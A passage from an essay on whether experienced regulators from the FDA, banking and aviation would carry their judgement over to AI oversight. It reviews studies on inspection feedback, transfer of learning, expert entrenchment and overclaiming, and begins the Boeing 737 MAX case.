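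Experience at other plants didn't clearly help either. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* also tests whether verdicts predicted recalls better when the investigator had inspected more plants elsewhere, and finds no consistent improvement. The total number of inspections is the kind of experience an employer would see on a CV. It is a crude measure of what someone has learned, and the study may have missed small gains. But the result is what one would expect if investigators rarely learn how their verdicts turned out.

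Ball, Siemsen and Shah estimated that never sending an investigator back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) puts the extra travel cost at $800,000. The estimate comes from a statistical model because the FDA had not tried the policy. It holds only if the repeat visits themselves cause the extra recalls.

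Of the 4,767 inspections, 3,197 were first visits, 1,285 were second visits, and only 285 (6%) were third or later visits. The 57% figure is therefore much less reliable than the loss of predictive power at the second visit.

### Complacency and its rivals

The researchers suggest that investigators grow familiar with a plant's managers, who then relax their standards. Several other explanations are possible. The FDA doesn't assign investigators at random, and the appendix shows that repeat visits were more common at plants making devices that need premarket approval, the agency's strictest form of review. The model adjusts for this difference, but it can't adjust for the agency's worries about a plant if the data don't record them.

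Results in the appendix make two simple versions of complacency less likely. Returning investigators were about as willing as newcomers to call for official action, so they hadn't obviously become more lenient. The pattern also held when the researchers compared different visits by the same investigator, so it didn't arise just because the FDA sent its weaker investigators back.

The recall hazard was higher with back-to-back visits by the same investigator, but lower when an investigator returned after a colleague's visit. Only 423 inspections followed a colleague's visit in this way, so the second estimate deserves caution. Still, the investigator already knew the plant in both cases, so the difference suggests that familiarity alone does not ruin judgement.

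Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 restaurant inspections in Florida by 358 inspectors. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones. The economists found that this was mainly because restaurants learned what a particular inspector cared about and fixed those things first, and because inspectors paid closer attention on their first visit than on later ones. Even after the study allowed for inspectors' different standards, a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

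Jin and Lee rejected the idea that restaurants were winning inspectors over. Few inspections led to a fine, and a separate office set the amount, so an inspector had little to offer a restaurant.

If device makers behave like restaurants, a returning investigator faces a wicked environment, because the company has fixed what the investigator criticised last time and the investigator takes this as a sign that the whole plant is better. An AI evaluator who runs similar tests on the same developer's models every few months could make the same mistake. This is an inference from factories and restaurants, but an AI office could guard against the mistake at little expense by changing both the tests and the testers.

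Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality, too. *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, in The Conversation, points out that companies issue nearly all medical recalls voluntarily, so a recall may reflect careful or honest managers as well as a faulty product. The study is good evidence that repeat verdicts predicted recalls poorly, but weaker evidence that investigators had become worse at judging plants.

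### Disagreement among drug reviewers

Drug reviewers can get feedback on their judgement from colleagues long before they see how patients fare. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval*, read the published files on all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found recorded disagreements in the files for 42 drugs, including 12 where there was disagreement about whether to approve the drug at all. Most disagreements were between disciplines or involved the agency's managers, and only about one in nine was between reviewers in the same discipline.

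Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, then followed the same drugs after approval, counting new or stronger warnings, safety announcements and withdrawals. The FDA later took safety action on 38.1% of the drugs that had divided the reviewers, compared with 62.1% of the others. The disputed drugs were more likely to have gone on sale with a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind (47.7% against 31.1%).

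Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement may have led the agency to take precautions early. A simpler possibility is that the agency has less to add when a drug already has a strong warning. Under either explanation, we can't tell which reviewer was right. For example, a reviewer who fears liver damage might persuade the agency to require a warning. If doctors then stop prescribing the drug to patients with weak livers and few people come to harm, the reviewer will look overcautious, because an effective warning reduces the evidence that it was needed.

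The study also covers only FDA-approved drugs and documented disputes. It gives an agency some reason to let reviewers argue openly, but no way to identify the most skilled reviewer.

### Borderline approvals

Reviewers could also learn from looking back at past decisions. *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals* (Schneider, 2021) describes a study by Perrine Janiaud and colleagues at Stanford, working with FDA statisticians. They examined 22 drugs that the agency approved between 2013 and 2018 after first rejecting them because of doubts about whether they worked.

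In 15 of the 22 cases the company resolved the doubts with additional data, and in the other 7 it supplied no new information. Some decisions changed when a different division of the agency took over the drug, and in two cases the company helped its case by reminding the FDA of its own earlier decisions. None of the 22 decision memos referred to the reasoning in any other approval.

Janiaud and colleagues compare this with the law, where judges cite earlier judgments, and recommend a searchable database of past decisions. Experienced reviewers may remember old cases without citing them, and 22 borderline drugs are not typical of the agency's work. Inconsistency also doesn't show which decisions were wrong. But a reviewer who never writes down how a case resembles earlier ones will find it hard to learn later whether the comparison was sound.

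### Approvals just before a deadline

The 1992 deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues found that priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak existed before the deadlines.

They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. The second figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are so rare, and its published standard error is compatible with anything from about 1.5 to about 30 times.

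The FDA disputed an earlier version of this research. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency released its own figures in 2008. They showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted some errors and found others in the FDA's records. In his corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

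Reviewers may simply need until the deadline to decide on the difficult drugs. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the disease and how new the type of treatment was, but acknowledge that they couldn't rule out every hidden difference. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) reports that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more adverse effects. This makes the explanation less convincing, because it is hard to see why decisions on difficult drugs would fall just before a holiday.

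All of this evidence is observational. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of 15 studies, found that few estimated causal effects and few accounted for the clinical evidence for the drugs.

If rushing does cause mistakes, a reviewer who happened to get more last-minute cases would have more withdrawals than an equally skilled colleague. None of these studies measures an individual's skill. A companion paper, *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), treats the quality of the FDA's judgement as beyond its scope. It also counts withdrawals in other countries, because an agency may be reluctant to revisit its own decisions. That reluctance would weaken the feedback further, since the agency that approved a drug also has a large say in whether anyone officially calls the approval a mistake.

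### How an institution can supply feedback

An agency can learn things that none of its officials could learn alone. The best-known example comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

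In 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to their own regulator, and NASA staff remove names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. Analysts look for patterns and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem.

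This system eases several feedback problems. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they provide lessons sooner and more often. A pilot can explain what caused the confusion, which makes the lesson less ambiguous. Some prevented accidents also become visible because the people who prevented them describe what almost happened.

People report only the incidents they notice and choose to reveal, so a rise in reports may reflect more danger or more candour. Near misses are also useful only if they resemble the accidents that officials want to prevent. It is reasonable to assume this of a near miss between two aircraft on the same approach, but it is less certain that a minor AI incident resembles a catastrophe. Even so, AI incident reports could give an oversight office many more cases to learn from than disasters alone would.

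Officials do not automatically learn from reports that bear on their own judgements. A certification engineer who accepted a confusing cockpit display will learn from pilots' complaints only if somebody connects the complaints with that decision and sends them to the engineer. The agency therefore has to record what the engineer expected and why. Training on past cases with known answers can make up for some of the feedback that officials still do not get.

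An engineer's good record may thus owe much to a reporting system, an accident database and colleagues who remember earlier cases. All of these stay at the FAA when the engineer leaves for an AI office. The engineer brings what he or she has already learned, but the office will have to build its own sources of feedback before the engineer can learn much about AI from experience.

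## Near and far transfer: what experts carry into a new field

An engineer who leaves an aviation authority for an AI office starts with only the lessons of aircraft certification. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean applying a skill outside the setting where one learned it. Near transfer happens between similar situations, as when a driver switches to another make of car. Far transfer happens between very different ones, as it would if studying Latin made someone better at mathematics.

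Researchers have disagreed for over a century about how common far transfer is. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some researchers think evidence of transfer is very hard to find, while others think it is everywhere.

### Measuring the distance between two jobs

Researchers disagree about far transfer partly because they mean different things by "far". Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that researchers have been comparing things that differ in too many ways. They propose describing any case of transfer along nine dimensions, and reject the search for a single figure showing how much far transfer occurs.

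Three of the dimensions concern the skill itself. It may be a fixed procedure, such as comparing a borrower's income with the repayments due, or a general principle, such as checking a firm's own grades against a sample. The benefit may be speed, accuracy or a better approach, so a recruit might ask better questions about AI than other newcomers without answering them any more accurately. The new task may make it obvious which skill to use, or leave people to think of it unaided. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training for older people, transfer is most likely under this scheme when people apply a deep principle to a specific task, the old and new tasks have similar requirements, and little depends on memory.

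The other six dimensions describe how far the new setting is from the old one. The table applies them to two moves a bank examiner might make: from examining a bank's governance to examining an AI company's, and from reading loan files to reading model evaluation results. The scores are inferred from what the jobs involve, since nobody has measured either move.

| Dimension | Bank governance to AI company governance | Loan files to model evaluations |
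|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain (the subject) | Medium: boards and internal auditors have similar roles, but they discuss unfamiliar risks | Far: a borrower's default and a model's abilities have different causes |
| Physical context (the place) | Near: company offices and meeting rooms | Medium: some of the work moves to a computer testing environment |
| Temporal context (the time since learning) | Near, if the examiner changes jobs directly | Near, if the examiner changes jobs directly |
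| Functional context (the purpose) | Near: an official assessment of a firm | Near: an official check on a firm's own assessment |
| Social context (alone or with others) | Near: interviews with managers, and discussion with fellow examiners | Medium: the examiner now depends on machine-learning specialists |
| Modality (the form of the material) | Near: minutes, reports and conversation | Far: code, transcripts of a model's behaviour, and statistics from thousands of runs |

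The governance move is nearer on most dimensions. But there is no agreed way to add up the scores, and a large distance on even one dimension might prevent transfer.

A shared label can also make two tasks seem more alike than they are. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes an experiment in which students applied what they had learned about bat wings to the design of aircraft. In another experiment, students failed to transfer between two ideas from the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution.

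The word "governance" could likewise cover tasks to which an examiner's experience transfers unequally. An examiner can find out whether bad news reaches an AI company's board much as they would at a bank. But deciding whether the board was right to release a model after hearing the news takes knowledge of AI, and the examiner's experience transfers to that about as poorly as it does to the evaluations.

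### The general and the tumour

In the best-known experiments on far transfer, Gick and Holyoak (1980, *Analogical Problem Solving*) told students about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives the full dose. Fewer than 10% of students thought of this without help.

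Other students first memorised a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it is mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines, so the general divides the army into small groups that converge on the fortress by different roads. The story has nothing to do with medicine, but its solution has the same structure.

In one experiment, students memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones, took a few minutes' break and then tried the tumour puzzle. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 (92%) solved the puzzle. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 (20%) solved it. Two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

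Both groups had recalled the story about equally well, so poor memory can't explain the difference. The hint didn't say which story to use or how to use it. *Transfer* divides the process into three steps: recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it and applying it. Most students without a hint failed at the first step.

The groups were small, but other results show a similar pattern. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the puzzle before any hint and 76% had solved it by the end, compared with 10% of students who had read an unrelated story. According to Pedone (2001), typically about 10% of people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments solved the puzzle with no story and 30% with one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

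Small changes of setting can affect whether people apply a solution they have already learned. Needham and Begg (1991) report that in one experiment, students who had read two stories with the right structure transferred the solution to a puzzle without prompting. In another experiment, such students did not transfer it when a new experimenter handed out the puzzle in a different ink and typeface. A bank examiner who joins an AI office faces a much larger change, with a new employer, colleagues, paperwork and subject.

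Unhelpful ideas can carry over too. Gick and Holyoak asked some students to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Of these, 42% later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14% of the other students. Spreading it over time would damage the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The instructions asked for every idea, so the students may not have believed that this one would work.

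Gick and Holyoak warn against generalising too far from a single puzzle and a few stories, but their results suggest that regulators may not notice when what they already know applies to AI. A certification engineer may know that a part can pass a test because the test was gentler than real service, yet not connect this with an AI evaluation in which the testers made only a brief attempt to draw out a dangerous ability. If failure to notice is the main obstacle, a colleague's reminder could remove much of it with little effort.

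### Chess, music and memory training

Some people hope that demanding work strengthens the mind more generally, so that years of reading drug trials make someone a better judge of anything. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) tested a version of this idea by pooling experiments on children and young adolescents who had learned chess or music, or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a short period.

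Chess training appeared at first to raise scores on mental tests and school subjects by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Music training appeared to raise scores by 0.16 standard deviations, and memory training by 0.12.

The gains nearly vanished in the better experiments, which gave the comparison group another new activity so that excitement or high expectations couldn't explain the result. The effect of music was 0.25 compared with children who did nothing extra, but 0.03 compared with children who did something else. For memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study gave the comparison group another activity, and it found an effect of 0.10. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, which is near transfer.

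Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined 14 pooled analyses of cognitive training, which included adults and older people and also covered video games. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the average far transfer was zero. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, report a total of 21,968 participants and corrected estimates of far transfer between −0.03 and 0.02 for the separate kinds of training.

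Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability. Sala and Gobet attribute this to bright people being more likely to take up chess and do well at it. An employer could similarly mistake a regulator's general ability for skill learned on the job. If a former drug reviewer excels at AI oversight, drug review may have taught the skill, or the drug agency may have hired an unusually capable person.

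### Short courses and long careers

Most of these experiments involved fairly short training, and the participants were mostly learning something new, whereas an experienced regulator may have 20 years of practice. The experiments also tested whether training improves general mental ability, which is a different question. An engineer's experience could help with AI without having made the engineer more intelligent, as long as the two jobs have some parts in common.

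This is roughly the common-elements theory, which Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 and which Sala and Gobet think their results support. For a drug reviewer, for example, spotting that an AI company has left out inconvenient results may be quite near transfer, even though drugs and AI models are very different.

Long practice could make transfer easier by helping people see the principle behind a problem. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe research in which expert physicists approached problems through the underlying principle, such as conservation of momentum, while beginners focused on superficial features, such as a sloping plane. Someone who sees the principle is more likely to notice that a new problem resembles an old one.

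But much of what experts learn is very specific. After a brief look at a chessboard, masters can reconstruct a position from a real game much better than novices, but Larrick and Feiler report that masters have no such advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Sala and colleagues cite studies of chess players and doctors in which experts did significantly worse outside their specialism, even within their own field.

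*Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990) describes a study in which experienced auditors were better than inexperienced ones at judging how often different errors occur in financial statements, but no better at judging how often different words occur. In another study, experienced auditors were better at using an analogy to explain an unexpected figure in a company's accounts, but not at a general test of analogies. So there was no sign that auditing had improved their general reasoning, and it would be surprising if bank examination improved examiners'.

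### Experts on unfamiliar problems

A few studies have given experts a problem from outside their specialism. Voss, Greene, Post and Penner (1983), in *Problem-Solving Skill in the Social Sciences*, asked people how they would raise crop production if they ran the Soviet agriculture ministry. Specialists on the Soviet Union first worked out why production was low and what political limits any reform would face. They then proposed a few broad solutions and defended them at length. Students tended to list separate causes with a remedy for each. Chemistry professors answered much as the students did, despite their scientific training.

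Experts keep more of their skill when the new field is close to their own. Schraagen (1993), in *How Experts Solve a Novel Problem in Experimental Design*, asked psychologists and students to design an experiment about the taste of cola. Some of the psychologists were skilled at designing experiments but had never studied taste. They still broke the problem into parts and worked through them in a sensible order, but their designs suffered because they knew too little about taste.

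Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, gave a problem about memory to memory researchers, to psychologists from other areas and to undergraduates. The psychologists from other areas shared many general skills with the memory researchers, such as designing an experiment to test a theory and relating the results back to it. Many bright undergraduates lacked those skills. Research training therefore seems to have taught something more general than facts about one topic.

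What people practise seems to determine which general skills they gain. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at different stages of their courses. Psychology students improved greatly at applying statistical ideas to everyday problems, medical students improved less, and law and chemistry students hardly improved. Law, psychology and medical students got better at reasoning with conditions, such as "only if", but chemistry students didn't.

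Larrick and Feiler describe how even short lessons on the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, improved people's reasoning about various everyday decisions. Training in weighing costs and benefits helped even when the later decisions came from a different context or a month afterwards.

These successes are consistent with Sala and Gobet's results, because the lessons taught a particular rule and then tested whether people used it, whereas chess and memory training aimed to improve thinking as a whole. So a drug reviewer who has used statistical rules for years has a good chance of applying them to AI evaluations, though this is an inference, since Lehman and colleagues studied students and not regulators.

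Larrick and Feiler suspect that people can develop a general skill at structuring decisions and, to some extent, at gathering information for them, such as by looking for evidence against their own view. But they suspect that judging which cues are valid, and how much weight each deserves, takes knowledge of the field. They say that researchers have hardly studied the question. Their view fits Schraagen's psychologists, who kept their method but lacked the knowledge it required.

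All the experts in the studies by Schraagen and by Schunn and Anderson worked on problems within psychology. A drug-trial statistician who starts reviewing AI evaluations might be in a similar position, because both jobs involve judging experiments. A certification engineer who must predict how an AI agent will behave may be more like the chemists in the agriculture ministry.

### Two tasks in one profession

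Experience can fail to carry over even between tasks that look almost the same. Bonner compared two risks that auditors assess. Control risk is the risk that a company's own accounting checks will miss a serious error. Analytical procedure risk is the risk that the auditor will also miss it when comparing the accounts with expected figures, such as predicted sales.

Assessing control risk and assessing analytical procedure risk both require auditors to choose relevant cues, evaluate each one and combine them into a rating. Auditors learn to assess control risk early in their careers, but get little training or practice with analytical procedure risk in their first two years. If experience simply made people better auditors, it should help about equally with both tasks, but if it taught them particular tasks, the gap between experienced and inexperienced auditors should be wider for analytical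 procedure risk.

In the more informative of Bonner's two experiments, 64 auditors each rated 16 cases of one kind of risk, with five cues per case. Nobody knew the right answers, so Bonner used an existing version of the lens model that compares two judges with each other. She fitted a formula to each auditor's ratings and measured how closely the predictions of each pair of formulas matched. This measure, called G in the lens model equation, shows how similarly two auditors weight the cues.

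| Average agreement on how to weight the cues (G) | Control risk | Analytical procedure risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced auditors (nearly six years on average) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Inexperienced auditors (about two years on average) | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The gap was much wider for the task that newer auditors hadn't yet learned. The formulas fitted their ratings almost as well as they fitted those of experienced auditors (0.87 against 0.93), so each newer auditor was applying a fairly steady set of weights, but the weights differed from one auditor to the next. An AI office that hired several bank examiners might also find that few of them agreed, even if each worked methodically.

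Experienced auditors could agree with one another and all be wrong. The study also compared different people at different stages instead of following the same people as they learned. But if the groups differed only in ability, the difference should show up about equally in both tasks.

Bonner's other experiment suggests that time in a job is not enough. She asked 66 auditors to pick out the relevant cues from a list of 16. For analytical procedure risk, experienced auditors did better than inexperienced ones at only one of the two firms she studied. That firm's manual had an assessment form and extensive instructions on which cues to consider, while the other firm gave less guidance. Bonner thinks differences in training may explain the result. If so, an AI office could help its recruits by writing down which cues matter, where these are known.

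### Is regulation a general craft?

Supporters of hiring experienced regulators for AI oversight could argue as follows:

1. Regulators in every field do the same kinds of work. They check a company's evidence, judge the people behind it and decide when to act.
2. Doing the same kind of work takes the same skill.
3. People use a skill wherever it would help.
4. Experienced regulators will therefore be good at overseeing AI.

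The description of the work is fair in general terms. But Bonner's results weaken the idea that the same kind of work takes the same skill, because auditors had to learn her two tasks separately even though the tasks had nearly identical structures. If assessing one audit risk doesn't fully prepare people to assess another, assessing a bank's risks is unlikely to prepare them fully to assess a model's.

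Gick and Holyoak's results weaken the claim that people use a skill wherever it would help. Veteran regulators may notice more easily where a principle applies, because they know their principles far better than a student knows a story read a few minutes earlier, and an employer can always give them the hint. But a hint can't supply knowledge that people never had, so it would not have taught the chemistry professors why Soviet farms produced so little.

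Sceptics could make the opposite argument:

1. Expertise consists of knowledge about a particular field.
2. Knowledge about one field is of little use in another.
3. AI is a different field from aircraft, drugs and banking.
4. Regulators' expertise will therefore not carry over to AI.

Larrick and Feiler list the lack of transfer between fields among the main findings of research on expertise. Even so, the evidence weakens the claim that expertise is only knowledge of a field. The psychologists Schraagen studied approached an unfamiliar topic in an orderly way, and the psychology students Lehman and colleagues studied applied statistics to everyday life.

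AI technology differs from what regulators have overseen before, but some of what an overseer examines does not. AI companies have boards, internal auditors and commercial reasons to report good news, much as banks do. For an examiner who looks at these things, the move to AI is a fairly near transfer on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. Knowledge of cues and how much weight to give them carries over least, because people seem to learn it task by task.

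The evidence suggests that a regulator's expertise carries over to AI only in part, whereas both arguments treat it as all or nothing. Experienced regulators will probably ask many of the right questions, especially if reminded which parts of their old work apply. But they are unlikely to answer those questions much better than other intelligent newcomers when the answers depend on cues they haven't learned. None of the studies tested regulators who had moved to AI, so this is a prediction.

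A former drug reviewer who reads that a model failed in all 50 attempts to plan the production of a dangerous virus will probably ask how the developer chose the attempts, whether it left any out and what would have counted as success. But to know whether 50 failures are reassuring, the reviewer would also need to know how much a model's performance can change with better instructions or tools, and the reviewer wouldn't have learned that from drug trials. Larrick and Feiler see potential value in pairing someone who is good at decisions in general with an expert in the field. In an AI office, the drug reviewer could question the developer together with a machine-learning researcher, who would be better able to judge the answers.

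## Entrenchment: how experience can mislead in a new field

A drug reviewer who can't tell whether 50 failed attempts are reassuring can ask a colleague. It is worse if the reviewer relies on experience and reaches the wrong answer. Psychologists call it negative transfer when earlier learning makes someone do worse at a new task than they would have without it.

A few of the signs of infection that Kahneman and Klein mention are reversed in newborn babies compared with adults. A nurse who moved to newborn care after years with adult patients could therefore mistake a danger sign for a reassuring one, where a trainee would only be puzzled.

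An employer can distinguish negative transfer from a mere lack of skill by comparing veterans with equally able newcomers. If the veterans do worse, rather than just no better, their experience is harming their work and not merely failing to help.

The lens model shows why working methodically doesn't solve the problem. If hunches add nothing, a judge's accuracy is G × Re × Rs. In an invented example, the cues in the new field are weak (Re of 0.4). A newcomer with roughly sensible weights (G of 0.3) and little consistency (Rs of 0.6) has an accuracy of 0.07. A veteran whose old weights point the wrong way (G of −0.3) but are applied steadily (Rs of 0.9) has an accuracy of −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. Whenever G is negative, greater consistency makes accuracy worse.

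### How expert knowledge becomes rigid

Cognitive entrenchment is the loss of flexibility that can come with highly stable expert knowledge. *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) introduced the idea, starting from the concept of a schema. Law Department Management Blog's *Cognitive entrenchment* describes schemas as networks of facts, concepts, relationships and memories. Experts' schemas tend to be larger and have more connections than novices' schemas, which helps experts decide quickly.

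Dane defines entrenchment as a high level of stability in these schemas, and suggests that it arises partly because experts use them so often. A bank examiner, for example, may apply the same beliefs about how banks get into trouble to hundreds of banks. The beliefs come to mind faster each time, and they support one another, so the examiner can't easily revise one without revising the others. When a new kind of firm arrives, the old beliefs may come to mind before the examiner has looked for better ones.

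Dane thinks entrenchment is avoidable. He proposes that it also depends on experts' working environment and where they direct their attention, so those who face changing conditions or attend to things outside their field should stay more flexible. On this view, an examiner who has seen several kinds of financial crisis would be a safer recruit than one who spent the same number of years in a quiet period.

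Phan and Ngu (2021), in *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty*, argue instead that people stick to a course because they feel certain how it will turn out and find that certainty comfortable. If so, an examiner might see an alternative and still avoid it. Encouragement from a manager could help that examiner, but not one who never thought of the alternative. Both papers are theoretical, so the evidence for rigidity has to come from experiments.

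### Tax advisers, fire commanders and chess players

In *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991) ran three experiments with students on an introductory tax course and experienced tax practitioners from multinational accounting firms. In the first, participants read a decided case, which was analogous to the tax problem they then worked on for only some of them. Reading an analogous case helped students and practitioners a little, and about equally.

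The researchers then tried to make the connection easier to use by having participants study the case in a way that suited the later problem and by giving them more than one analogous case. Students now transferred more of what they had read, but practitioners transferred less. The most experienced practitioners accounted for the drop, while the less experienced ones benefited as expected. The extra help seems to have reminded the most experienced practitioners of a tax rule they had applied so often that it had become automatic, and the rule interfered with the lesson from the cases.

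The researchers didn't expect this result and explained it only after going back over the answers, so their explanation needs more support than a confirmed prediction would. Still, it complicates the idea that a reminder will help a regulator see where old knowledge applies, because the reminder may also call up an ingrained rule that doesn't fit.

Experts can also hold two conflicting pieces of knowledge without noticing. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experts to predict how bushfires would spread. Fires tend to travel with the wind and uphill, so wind and slope have opposite effects when a light wind blows downhill. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors in these cases.

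In a second experiment, the researchers changed the story but kept the physical conditions the same. When the crew had to bring the fire under control, experts tended to predict wrongly that it would follow the wind. When the crew had lit the fire themselves, to burn off fuel in the path of a larger one, experts correctly predicted that it would go uphill. Novices' predictions didn't depend on the story in this way.

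The fire experts therefore knew the right answer but recalled it in only one of the two situations. A former bank examiner might likewise question a developer's figures closely in an examination file but accept the same figures in a research paper. Nobody has tested this, but an employer could by showing a recruit the same facts in two formats.

Studies of chess players measure the damage more precisely. According to Larrick and Feiler, masters quickly generate a few very good moves, while novices consider more moves and have less sense of which are best. This saves masters a lot of time, but a familiar idea can crowd out a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave players positions with both a familiar way to win and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped many experts from finding the better one and lowered their performance to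 about that of players three standard deviations below them in skill. In related work, eye-movement recordings showed that players kept looking at the squares involved in their first idea, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives.

But Bilalić and colleagues also found that the effect weakened as players became more expert. This seems to conflict with the tax study, in which the most experienced people did worst. The difference may be because chess ratings measure skill, whereas years in tax practice measure only time. If so, a record of good decisions is a better sign of flexibility than a long career, but few regulators can show such a record because they get so little feedback.

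### Claiming knowledge of things that don't exist

Regulators who know the limits of their knowledge can ask for help before an old habit does damage. Researchers can measure whether people recognise those limits by testing for overclaiming, which means claiming knowledge of something one can't know. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew various terms, some of which the researchers had made up. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, counts 570 participants across five studies.

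*Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a set of experiments in which 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning participants that some terms were fictitious made them more cautious overall but didn't remove the link, so these people weren't simply trying to impress the researchers.

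To test cause and effect, the final study randomly assigned participants to take an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and were then more likely to claim familiarity with places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

The experiments measured whether people felt like experts, although experts themselves are blamed in Fradera's headline. The same researchers, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, later separated actual expertise from feeling like an expert in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024). They pooled 17 studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more about a topic overclaimed modestly less, but feeling like an expert still made overclaiming more likely.

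People who move to a new field can feel that they know more about it than they do. A drug reviewer starting at an AI office may still feel like an expert on evidence, and many documents there will use familiar words such as "trial", "control" and "adverse event". According to *New article in OBHDP* (2025), a summary of seven further studies by the same team, people are more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms when they appear among familiar ones. They notice how many terms they recognise, infer that they know the subject, and assume they know the rest. An AI report that uses the vocabulary of drug trials might therefore mislead a drug reviewer more than one full of strange terms would.

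A short course may not correct this overconfidence. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more knowledge of made-up finance terms than students from another class did. A psychology and law class had a similar effect, and overclaiming was still higher two years later. Basic training about GPS also increased overclaiming in experiments that randomly assigned who received it. A week of lessons on machine learning could therefore teach a regulator more about AI but make them worse at recognizing what they don't know.

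Real expertise doesn't remove the problem either. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall than non-experts, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were also wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Experience can also mislead regulators in their own field when something important changes inside a familiar product. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

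The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. Boeing added a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control.

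In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, the pilots would quickly notice, correct the aircraft's pitch and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure to cut power to the stabiliser motor. It therefore classed the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A congressional investigation in 2020 found a Boeing document that put a typical reaction at about four seconds. The document also recorded that a reaction of more than ten seconds in a simulator had led to a catastrophic result.

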